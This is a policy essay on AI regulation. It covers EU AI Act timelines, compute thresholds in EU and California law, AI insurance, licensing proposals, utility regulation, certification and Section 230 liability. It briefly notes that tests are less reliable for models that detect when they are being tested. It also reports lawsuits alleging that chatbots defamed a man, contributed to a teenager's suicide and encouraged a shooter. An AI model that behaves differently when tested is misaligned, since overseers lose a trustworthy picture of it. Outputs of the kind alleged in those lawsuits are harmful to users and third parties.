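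The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) records in an update from October 2026. That month they published the first standard, on how providers should manage quality. The rest were still in preparation.

Adam Leon Smith, who chairs an industry consortium on AI quality, describes heated arguments among the hundreds of experts involved. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, he attributes them partly to a conflict between finishing on time and getting the technical content right. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that the process was not open or inclusive enough. Writing standards for AI was also harder than writing them for wiring. The delegates who met in New York in 1896 had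 rival codes that electricians were already using, but nobody had a working code for bias in hiring software.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed starting the rules for high-risk AI only once standards and other support were ready, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The Commission also proposed final dates by which the rules would start regardless. The European Parliament and the member states kept only the fixed dates, which gives companies more certainty but means the rules will start even if the standards don't exist.

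The result was European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for Annex III were due to start. It gives the late standards as a reason for the delay, along with the slow appointment of national authorities. In December 2026 the timetable is as follows:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices |
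| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and fines for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products under Annex I (originally 2 August 2027) |
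| 2 August 2030 | Compliance by older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the Omnibus changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels has only gained time. She considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive. Most of those demands survived, but the Omnibus did narrow some. For example, AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as serving a safety function, and most of the rules for AI in machinery will move into the EU's machinery law.

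The exemption for systems already on the market has drawn less notice than the new dates but may matter as much. A high-risk system on sale before the rules begin does not have to comply until its design changes significantly, unless it is meant for public authorities, and the provider can keep selling new copies. New editions of the electrical code also exempt most old buildings, but they apply to every new one. A company that launches a CV-ranking program in November 2027 can sell it to new customers for years, as long as it does not significantly change the design. The exemption therefore gives companies a reason to rush products out before the deadline and leave them unchanged afterwards.

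### The electrical code and the EU standards compared

| Step | US electrical code | EU rules for high-risk AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who started it | Insurers, who paid for fires | Legislators |
| What the writers began with | Several codes already in use | General duties in the Act |
| Time to the first text | About a year after the 1896 conference | Almost three and a half years after the request |
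| Legal force | Insurance terms first, then city and state law | Law first, with optional standards |
| Who checks | Site inspectors and a testing laboratory | The provider itself for most Annex III uses |
| Revision | A private committee, now every three years | Private committees, with a check by the Commission |

The order of events explains much of the difference. American cities adopted wiring rules that electricians had already tried out on thousands of buildings. The EU set the duties first, and then found that agreeing on ways to meet them took a long time. If the standards are late again, companies will face a legal duty in December 2027 with no agreed way to meet it, and small companies will find it hardest to work out their own.

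The EU had a good reason not to wait for private bodies. Fire insurers gained directly from better wiring, but no insurer receives a claim when a biased program rejects a job applicant who never learns why. The early electrical code did little for linemen for much the same reason. A standard for hiring software probably needed a law to get started.

Outside checking is weaker under the Act than it was under the electrical code. Independent bodies have a role in assessing regulated products and some biometric systems, such as face recognition, but providers of most other Annex III systems do their own assessments. Self-assessment is cheaper and quicker, and national authorities can inspect a system later. But no outside inspector has to check these systems before use, as electrical inspectors checked wiring before anyone turned on the power.

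The Act has been fairly easy to change so far. The Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to law, and legislators also used it to ban "nudification" apps, a problem that had grown since they wrote the original text. The Commission can add high-risk uses to Annex III without a new law if they fall within the areas already listed.

### The EU's 10²⁵ line

A list of uses does not work well for a general-purpose model, because it has no single use. The Act therefore gives providers of these models separate duties, with stricter ones for models that pose a "systemic risk". The test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", which roughly means that it matches the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce any serious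 risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

A provider whose model is above the computing-power threshold can still argue that the model is not as capable as the threshold implies (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model that falls below it, based on factors such as test results and number of users. The threshold therefore determines whether the provider or the Commission has to make the case. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can inspect models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

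### California's 10²⁶ line

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 told companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state bills still used the threshold. California's SB 1047, from 2024, covered models that exceeded it and cost more than $100 million to train. Requiring both conditions was a mistake because computing gets cheaper every year, so a model trained a few years later with the same number of operations could have fallen outside the law by costing less.

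Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialised models might be "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones it covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which dropped the cost condition and kept the 10²⁶ threshold. It took effect in January 2026 and requires much less of companies than SB 1047 would have.

SB 53 counts the computing power used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning or other modification by the developer. A developer must publish a report when it releases a model above the threshold. It must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, uses the same 10²⁶ threshold. The version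 the legislature originally passed would also have covered some smaller models trained on the output of larger ones.

### How a threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. If that rate continues, a result that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need the following number after *t* years:

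operations needed = 10²⁶ ÷ 6ᵗ

| Years later | Operations needed for the same result |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ |

If the computation needed to match a given model keeps falling sixfold a year, then in about fifteen months a developer could match a model that only just reaches California's threshold today while staying below even the EU's. EU negotiators settled on 10²⁵ operations in December 2023. At the same rate, a developer could now match a model at that threshold with about 4.6 × 10²² operations, less than the 10²³ that the Commission's guidelines use as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. The sixfold rate is an average and may not hold for every skill, but even a threefold rate would cut the requirement by a factor of 27 in three years.

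On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had been trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record on a widely used index of AI benchmarks in November, but Kaplan's remark does not show whether it was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

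SB 53 presumably still applies to Anthropic. If most of its models were below the threshold, some were presumably above it, and training one such model makes a company a "frontier developer". The law also counts the operations used to train an earlier model that the developer later modified, which a company's own total might leave out. But the duty to publish a report applies to each model separately, so a company can release one of the most capable models in the world without a report if it trained the model efficiently enough. Anthropic publishes long reports on its models anyway, but the law was meant for companies that would prefer not to.

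As a threshold ages, it also starts to cover ordinary models that are nowhere near the frontier, because chips get cheaper and training budgets grow. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models were about to exceed the EU's threshold. Raising it to 10²⁶ would exempt these models, but it would also exempt some of the efficient ones that deserve attention, so no single number can leave out the ordinary models and still cover the efficient ones.

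### Who can change the number

*Article 51* of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to update the EU threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology. A new figure takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within three months, a period either can extend to six. This is more flexible than the American radio law of 1912, whose wavelength limits only Congress could change.

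The Commission hasn't used the power. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarised an internal February note that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. Bertuzzi reported that by April experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. In September, after the Omnibus, the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* still set the threshold at 10²⁵. Updating it is difficult partly because companies want a number they can plan around. If the threshold changed every year, they would find it harder to know which rules would apply to a model by the time they finished it.

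In California, only the legislature can change the computing-power threshold. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, so lawmakers will at least be told when the threshold is out of date. The 180-day email rule suggests this may not be enough.

### Compute, use or measured capability

Training compute is popular with lawmakers because it is easy to calculate. Suppose a developer has 20,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is realistic for a good data-centre chip of 2023. Together they do 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, passing 10²⁵ after about two weeks and 10²⁶ after almost five months. The developer can calculate both dates before training starts. The EU can therefore require it to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold,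 even if training has barely begun.

A regulator cannot get that kind of warning from a test of the finished model. In a 2024 paper, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds only as a first filter for deciding which models need a closer look. They proposed leaving decisions about safety measures to later evaluations. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, responded to this line of thinking the same year, arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. She pointed out that a model can also gain ability after training, for example when it gets more time to work on each answer.

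Wang and colleagues accept that technical measures appeal to regulators because they are easy to define, but think laws should use them sparingly and only after considering the alternatives. They think rules for whole models tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". They would regulate each use and everything that contributes to its risks, including parts that have nothing to do with AI. To prevent a biological attack, for instance, a government could require companies that sell DNA to check their orders.

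Rules based on use are sensible for hiring or lending, where the user is a known firm that an authority can inspect. They offer less reassurance against deliberate misuse, because an attacker will not register a high-risk use and a government may not know in advance which supplier to check. To address that danger, the law needs to reach the model's developer, and it needs a way to decide which developers to cover.

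The most direct way to decide which models a rule covers is to measure what they can do. An early draft of SB 1047 covered any model likely to perform as well as one above the compute threshold, but lawmakers had removed this clause by the summer of 2024. Such a rule would stay useful much longer than a fixed compute threshold. However, it would require every developer to test its models to find out whether the law applied, and the results would be less reliable for models that can detect when they are being tested.

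The EU uses computing power as an early warning, and the Commission can add a small but capable model or exempt a large but mediocre one. California's SB 53 doesn't allow such adjustments, so its definition of a frontier model depends entirely on the computing threshold. If efficiency keeps improving at near the present rate, California will need either a much lower threshold or a power to add individual models.

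### Insurers and testers for AI

Some companies hope to do for AI what Underwriters Laboratories did for electrical goods. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a San Francisco start-up that launched publicly in 2025, publishes a standard for AI agents, has products tested against it and offers insurance to firms whose products pass. Its founders cite Underwriters Laboratories as a precedent. Armilla, a Canadian company, sells insurance through the Lloyd's market in London against losses from AI that performs badly, such as a customer-service chatbot that gives wrong answers. The German reinsurer Munich Re has offered guarantees of AI performance since 2018.

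In 2020 Underwriters Laboratories published UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles. Under this standard, the manufacturer presents a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe, and an independent assessor evaluates that argument. This is probably the right approach for something that no laboratory could test in every situation. But the result depends more on the assessor's judgment than it did in UL's old wire tests, such as soaking a wire in water.

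The new insurers' main weakness is a shortage of data on losses. Electrical fires were so common in the early 1880s that the New England insurers could tell from a small sample of mills that between a quarter and a half of such mills would have one. If an insurer covers 500 companies using AI agents, and each has a 1 per cent chance of a large loss in a year, it should expect five claims. Three or seven would be quite normal, so a premium based on the first year could easily be wrong by 40 per cent. If the chance is one in 10,000, the insurer should expect a single claim in twenty years, by which time the companies will have changed their AI models many times.

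Public records don't give insurers all the information they need. The AI Incident Database, a volunteer project, collects reports of harm, mostly from the press. It is useful for learning what can go wrong, but insurers also need to know how many similar systems caused no harm and how much each failure cost.

Some insurers are trying to avoid AI claims. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from business policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for much of the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurers that exclude AI will have no AI claims to learn from. The insurers of 1881 already covered the buildings where electric lamps were being installed, so they received claims for electrical fires before they had thought about electricity.

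Compulsory reporting may produce better figures. From January 2027 California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents reported under SB 53, without naming the companies. It will cover few incidents, since the law applies only to the most serious events at a handful of developers. The EU's high-risk rules should eventually provide more data. Providers will have to report deaths, serious damage and breaches of fundamental rights, including harms that no insurer pays for. They must also enter most Annex III systems in an EU database, so officials can compare the number of incidents with the number of systems on the market. Because the rules were delayed, this count will not begin until December 2027.

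## Licensing, utility regulation and liability protection proposed for AI

Current laws for the most advanced AI models mainly require companies to test, publish and report. As of early December 2026, no American law requires a company to get permission before it trains or releases a general-purpose model. No regulator sets the price of AI, and no federal law gives AI developers a liability shield of their own. Politicians, academics and AI companies have proposed licensing, price regulation and a liability shield, and each proposal has a counterpart among the old rules for electricity, radio and the internet.

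### Approval before training or release

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that he would set up an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Congress did not create one. By 2026 Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were asking for something similar. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) compares their plans, which all call for outside experts to test the most powerful models before release and for a single body that could restrict access to dangerous ones.

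Their main argument is that a company in a race cannot safely slow down alone. On 30 November Amodei asked for the government to have the power to block training as well as releases, and for a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his reason: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

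Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) found in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* that the plans differ in how much power they would give a government.

| Proposal | What it covers | Grounds for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2023 | Any AI project above a set level of capability | Breach of safety standards |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Deployment of powerful models, and the data centres that train them | Breach of the licence conditions |
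| Anthropic, 2026 | Release of the most capable models, and later their training | "Significant risk of catastrophic harm" |
| Google, 2026 | A "significantly more capable" release | None, since the developer certifies itself |
| Meta, 2026 | Nothing before release | None |

Meta would instead give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training. It argues that delaying a release "even by a month" could cause the United States to lose its lead.

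Anthropic's plan is closer to a veto than to a licence. A licence makes a company wait for the authority to act, so delays hold up everyone, whereas a veto lets the company go ahead unless the authority objects, so delays may allow the release of a dangerous model. Amodei compares his proposed agency to the Federal Aviation Administration, which must approve an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. But aviation officials check designs against detailed published standards, and nobody has written equivalent standards for AI.

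### Refusals and informal pressure

The 1912 Radio Act gave the Secretary of Commerce no grounds for refusing a qualified applicant, while the 1927 Act gave the commission a "public interest" standard so vague that officials could use it to influence programmes. "Significant risk of catastrophic harm" is a much narrower standard, and a regulator could hardly cite it against a chatbot for its political opinions. Someone must still decide what counts as significant, and the evidence will mostly be tests that some models can recognise as tests. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for safeguards against misuse of the power to block.

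Officials can already pressure AI companies without a licensing law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, report that officials lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations. Herbert Hoover regulated radio in much the same way before 1926, using authority that the law did not clearly give him. A statute that stated the grounds for restricting a company and included a right of appeal might therefore restrain officials more than the present arrangement does.

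### Newcomers and the cost of approval

A radio licence was valuable because it kept other stations off the frequency. Approving one AI model doesn't prevent the approval of another, so the government could grant as many approvals as it liked, and none would have much resale value. Data centre licences, which Microsoft has proposed, carry more risk of becoming scarce and valuable. If the regulator were slow to license new data centres, developers would have to rent space from the owners of those already approved, and Microsoft is one of the largest owners.

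The barrier for newcomers would more likely be cost. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argues that audits and assessments are fixed costs that a large laboratory can absorb but a small company cannot. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg said much the same about rules for social media, according to Reason, a libertarian magazine. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1 per cent of a company's revenue at $20 billion a year, 4 per cent at $500 million and 40 per cent at $50 million.

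The main reply is that these plans cover only the most powerful models, and a company that can afford to train one can afford an audit. This holds as long as the definition is updated as the technology changes, because a fixed compute threshold would gradually cover smaller firms. Some safety advocates also want to cover small models that anyone can download and alter. Such a law would impose the costs Sacks describes on the companies he worries about.

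A simpler way to protect newcomers would be to keep competitors out of the AI approval process, since established radio stations used radio's approval process to delay new services. AI models don't interfere with each other as radio signals can, so Congress would have little reason to let competitors take part.

### An industry body instead of an agency

Google proposes a Federal AI Regulation Organization, which the industry would fund and the government would supervise. At first, auditors would mainly check whether a company had followed its own procedures. Hassabis has compared such a body to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers.

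Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because it enforces laws that Congress passed and answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. They note that even with that support, the campaign group Better Markets found little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately.

The wiring code of 1897 is a more encouraging precedent for private rules, but the insurers who shaped it had to pay for fire damage, whereas companies in Google's proposed body would pay fees whether or not another member's model did harm. Anthropic's plan deals with part of this problem. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would rate and assign outside evaluators so that companies could not choose the most lenient one. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* adds that fines would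 depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

### AI as a public utility

Altman has also said that he sees "a future where intelligence is a utility like electricity or water". Ganesh Sitaraman (2026), a law professor at Vanderbilt University, takes the comparison seriously in *AI as a Public Utility*. He points out that American utility law once also covered grain elevators, slaughterhouses and even blacksmiths. Courts and legislatures never had an exact test, but they looked for services that many other activities depend on and for features that weaken competition, such as high switching costs.

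He also argues that utility law does more than set businesses against consumers. Many of its rules protected one business from another, and some helped an industry grow. He thinks this explains why some people call the field antimonopoly law while others call it regulatory capture.

For AI, he asks which layers of the industry need regulation and which tools suit each. He and Tejas Narechania had addressed both questions in a 2023 policy brief from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator. The brief divides AI into chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Their recommended tools include rules requiring providers to treat customers equally, rules requiring systems to work together, and structural separation, which stops a firm from owning businesses in two layers. They also suggest public cloud computing.

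By Sitaraman's criteria, cloud computing is the best candidate for utility regulation. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two-thirds of the market, according to *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of a talk by Asad Ramzanali. Equitable Growth's *The AI Technology Stack* (2025) adds that changing provider can be difficult and expensive. The chip market is at least as concentrated, but customers can resell chips, and Sitaraman notes that utilities usually sell services rather than goods because buyers cannot resell a service.

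Models are harder to classify. A developer that supplies a model to start-ups can also launch products that compete with theirs. *AI Neutrality*, a January 2026 paper by Vanderbilt researchers, is about start-ups' dependence on these models. But start-ups can usually switch to another model.

### Would AI suit an exclusive franchise?

Having several companies each train a leading model is wasteful, but much less so than laying a second set of electricity cables in a street was. Suppose that training a leading model costs $2 billion a year and serving all customers costs $20 billion, however many companies share the work. One company would spend $22 billion, while four companies, each training its own model, would spend $28 billion. Competition would therefore lower the total cost if it cut the cost of serving customers by more than $6 billion, or 30 per cent.

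Cost-of-service regulation would also reward companies for spending more than they need to. If a regulator allowed a 7 per cent return on the money invested in training, a company that spent $2 billion would earn $140 million. If it trained an equally good model for $1 billion, it would earn only $70 million. Regulated power stations had a similar incentive to buy scrubbers.

The old argument that only a protected company can raise enough capital is weak for AI at present, because investors have put in trillions of dollars without any promise of a protected territory. That could change. A March 2026 paper, described on Vanderbilt University's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* page, covers what Congress should do if AI investment collapses. It proposes utility-style regulation and turning abandoned data centres into a public cloud. Buying equipment after its owner has failed should deter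 investors less than Britain's 1882 law did, because that law let a town force the sale of a successful business.

### Equal treatment

Equal-treatment rules have a better record than exclusive franchises because they let early internet companies use the telephone lines. A similar rule for cloud computing would stop Google, for example, from keeping its best chips for its own models while AI rivals waited.

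Equal treatment is hard to define when chips are short. Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 chips. Its own laboratory wants 60,000, and outside customers want 80,000. Dividing the chips in proportion to demand would give the laboratory about 43,000 and the customers about 57,000. But the company would have less reason to buy more chips for its own research, because outsiders could claim a share. Separating the laboratory from the cloud business would remove the conflict of interest, but the laboratory would lose the cloud profits that pay for much of its research.

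Definitions would matter too. The FCC spent more than twenty years arguing over whether broadband was telecommunications, because telephone and cable companies had combined two services in one product. Cloud companies already sell computing, storage and access to AI models together. A rule that covered only "computing" would give them a reason to bundle everything under another name.

### Certification as a legal defence

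California's Senate Bill 813 originally offered protection from lawsuits in return for meeting a safety standard, a bargain that economists recommend in theory, but the protection was later dropped. The original version would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI systems. A certificate would have been a defence against claims for injury or property damage unless the harm was intentional. Supporters, including a group of academics, argued that independent experts could keep up with the technology better than a government agency.

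The California Senate Judiciary Committee's 2025 analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, objected that the bill's liability protection amounted to near-total immunity. In its example, a company buys certified self-driving software, notices serious faults and sends its cars out anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the software's developer. The company would also have a reason not to look for faults, since knowing about them might make the harm look intentional.

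The certifiers would also have competed for customers, which could have lowered standards. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier. Business groups and consumer lawyers both opposed the bill, for different reasons. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, agreed to a weaker version in April 2025, and the law that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 is weaker than that version.

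| Version | Effect of certification or audit | The pedestrian's family |
|---|---|---|
| Bill of March 2025 | Complete defence, except for intentional harm | Loses, even if both firms were careless |
| Amendment of April 2025 | Court presumes the developer took due care | Needs contrary evidence against the developer, but can sue the car company as usual |
| Law of September 2026 | "Relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case | Has to prove negligence in the ordinary way |

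GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text of the law, which makes hiring a verifier voluntary. The verifier can charge the company it assesses, but the fee cannot depend on the result, which was also Underwriters Laboratories' practice. California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for approving verifiers. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors by 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance opposed them because national and international standards were still developing.

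The final law resembles the early arrangement for electrical goods, in which a laboratory's approval never protected a manufacturer from lawsuits. But electrical manufacturers needed that approval because insurance inspectors looked for it, and California has given AI developers no comparable reason to seek an audit. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Illinois, by contrast, requires the largest developers to have an independent audit every year under a law its governor signed in July 2026.

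The economic case for the original bill's protection was also weak, because fear of lawsuits has not visibly held back investment in AI.

### Federal plans to override state laws

Several plans in Congress would override (pre-empt) state AI laws. Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues for a single federal statute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* and considers a patchwork of state laws costly and confusing. Electricity companies made a similar complaint about city governments. It had some merit, since one large power station could serve dozens of towns, just as one AI model can now serve every state.

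In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would block some state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In return, four leading developers would face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times (*Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were considering a draft with stronger requirements, which would override state laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). A month later Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published her own principles, which include a federal testing role.

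The companies disagree about whether federal law should pre-empt state AI laws. Anthropic opposes pre-emption unless the federal law is at least as strong as its own proposals. OpenAI prefers to treat state laws as steps towards a national standard. Congress had passed none of these plans by early December, and the voluntary agreement the companies signed at the White House in September does not replace state law.

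The three-year limit in the June draft works like a sunset clause. If Congress did nothing, the states would get their powers back, which would usefully give companies that wanted one national rule a reason to support a permanent law. But Congress could extend the freeze, as it twice extended the radio commission's temporary powers.

The case for overriding state AI laws would be stronger if those laws conflicted more. California and New York use the same compute threshold, and both make large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Moving regulation to a higher level of government can also benefit companies that dislike the lower one, as it may have benefited Chicago's gas companies. Illinois has gone further than California by requiring audits, and a weak federal law could cancel that requirement.

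### Section 230 and what a chatbot writes

Section 230 protects a company only from claims about information that someone else provided. It defines the provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating or developing that information. A chatbot composes its answers using a model that the company trained, so the company seems at least partly responsible for them. Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, who proposed the law in 1995, have both said that it does not cover generative AI, although judges usually give little weight to what legislators say years later.

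Whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's maker may depend on what the chatbot did. Suppose someone asks it about Bell, a builder whom a forum user accused of disappearing with her deposit. If the chatbot quotes the forum post word for word, with a link, its maker can argue that it acted like a search engine. If it summarises ten posts and makes the accusation sound like an established fact, that argument is much weaker. If it invents a conviction for fraud, Section 230 should not apply, because no other person wrote the false statement.

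No appeals court appears to have ruled by early December 2026 on whether Section 230 protects AI companies from liability for what their chatbots say. Courts in the leading cases so far have relied on other law. In May 2025 a Georgia judge applied ordinary defamation law and ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely accused a radio host, Mark Walters, of embezzlement. The only person who saw the accusation hadn't believed it. The same month, a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with most of her claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's suicide. The company had not based its request for dismissal on Section 230, and the parties later agreed to settle.

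In another Florida case, a woman claims that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss her case, arguing that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. These are ordinary defences to a negligence claim.

California also bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, according to the summary of AB 316 in *New Laws 2026*. The Ninth Circuit took a similar approach to the federal hacking law in August 2026, as Mike Masnick explains on Techdirt's *negligence* page. It held that the person behind an AI agent, not the agent itself, accesses a computer. It may be harder to determine whether that person is the user or the developer.

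If an AI company relies on Section 230 in the Ninth Circuit, it will normally have to go through a trial before it can appeal a ruling that denies it protection. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, criticises that rule for its effect on websites. The rule would be easier to defend for chatbots, because nobody yet knows whether Section 230 covers them.

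### Ordinary law and "regulatory debt"

Law professor Zephyr Teachout thinks the licensing and liability proposals share a purpose. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she writes that AI companies want their own regulator, freedom from state laws and immunity from the antitrust laws that stop competitors from colluding. She blames Section 230 for the technology industry's expectation of special treatment. Instead of special treatment, she would strengthen ordinary liability, consumer protection and whistleblower law, and add safety laws. Many enforcers, such as state attorneys general and injured people, would be harder for the industry to capture than one federal agency.

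Teachout's best example is the car industry, where lawsuits led manufacturers to disclose dangers and helped bring about rules on seat belts. But liability works less well when the damage could exceed what the company owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $1 billion, because it can't lose more than it owns. It has no financial reason to spend more than $1 billion on prevention, even if the public would gain from its spending up to $10 billion. This is the best argument for checking the most dangerous models before release, and Teachout partly accepts it by calling for additional safety laws.

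Ramzanali and Lenhart worry more about "regulatory debt", which builds up when a government stretches old statutes to cover new technologies instead of passing laws that suit them. The use of export controls against Anthropic is a recent example. The term is an analogy with "technical debt", which programmers build up when quick fixes make software harder to change later. Ramzanali and Lenhart also argue that a law covering only a few leading developers would miss much of the problem, because AI companies depend on search engines, app stores and data brokers that Congress never properly regulated. They want a new expert agency to cover safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection together.

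The early internet laws aged badly mainly because Congress wrote the technology of the day into them. The 180-day email rule and the two classes of communications service both forced judges and officials to fit new technology into old definitions. The general duty to take reasonable care contains no such definition. When California considered SB 813, the Consumer Attorneys of California argued that judges already decide whether a company behaved reasonably and could take a certifier's standards into account.

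When courts decide case by case, they can learn from real events, and a mistake in one state need not spread to others. The Walters and Character.AI cases raised different problems, and a single rule written in 2023 might have handled one of them badly. But a settlement like Character.AI's sets no binding precedent, and the supreme courts that could set one may take years to hear a suitable case. Early rulings can also become hard to undo, as Zeran did.

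A new agency would avoid some of these delays, but Congress may be slow to create one. The FTC asked for a general privacy law in 2000, and Congress still has not passed it. Until an agency exists, the courts and the states are the main check on most AI products, and a federal law that overrode state laws before then would remove much of that check without replacing it.
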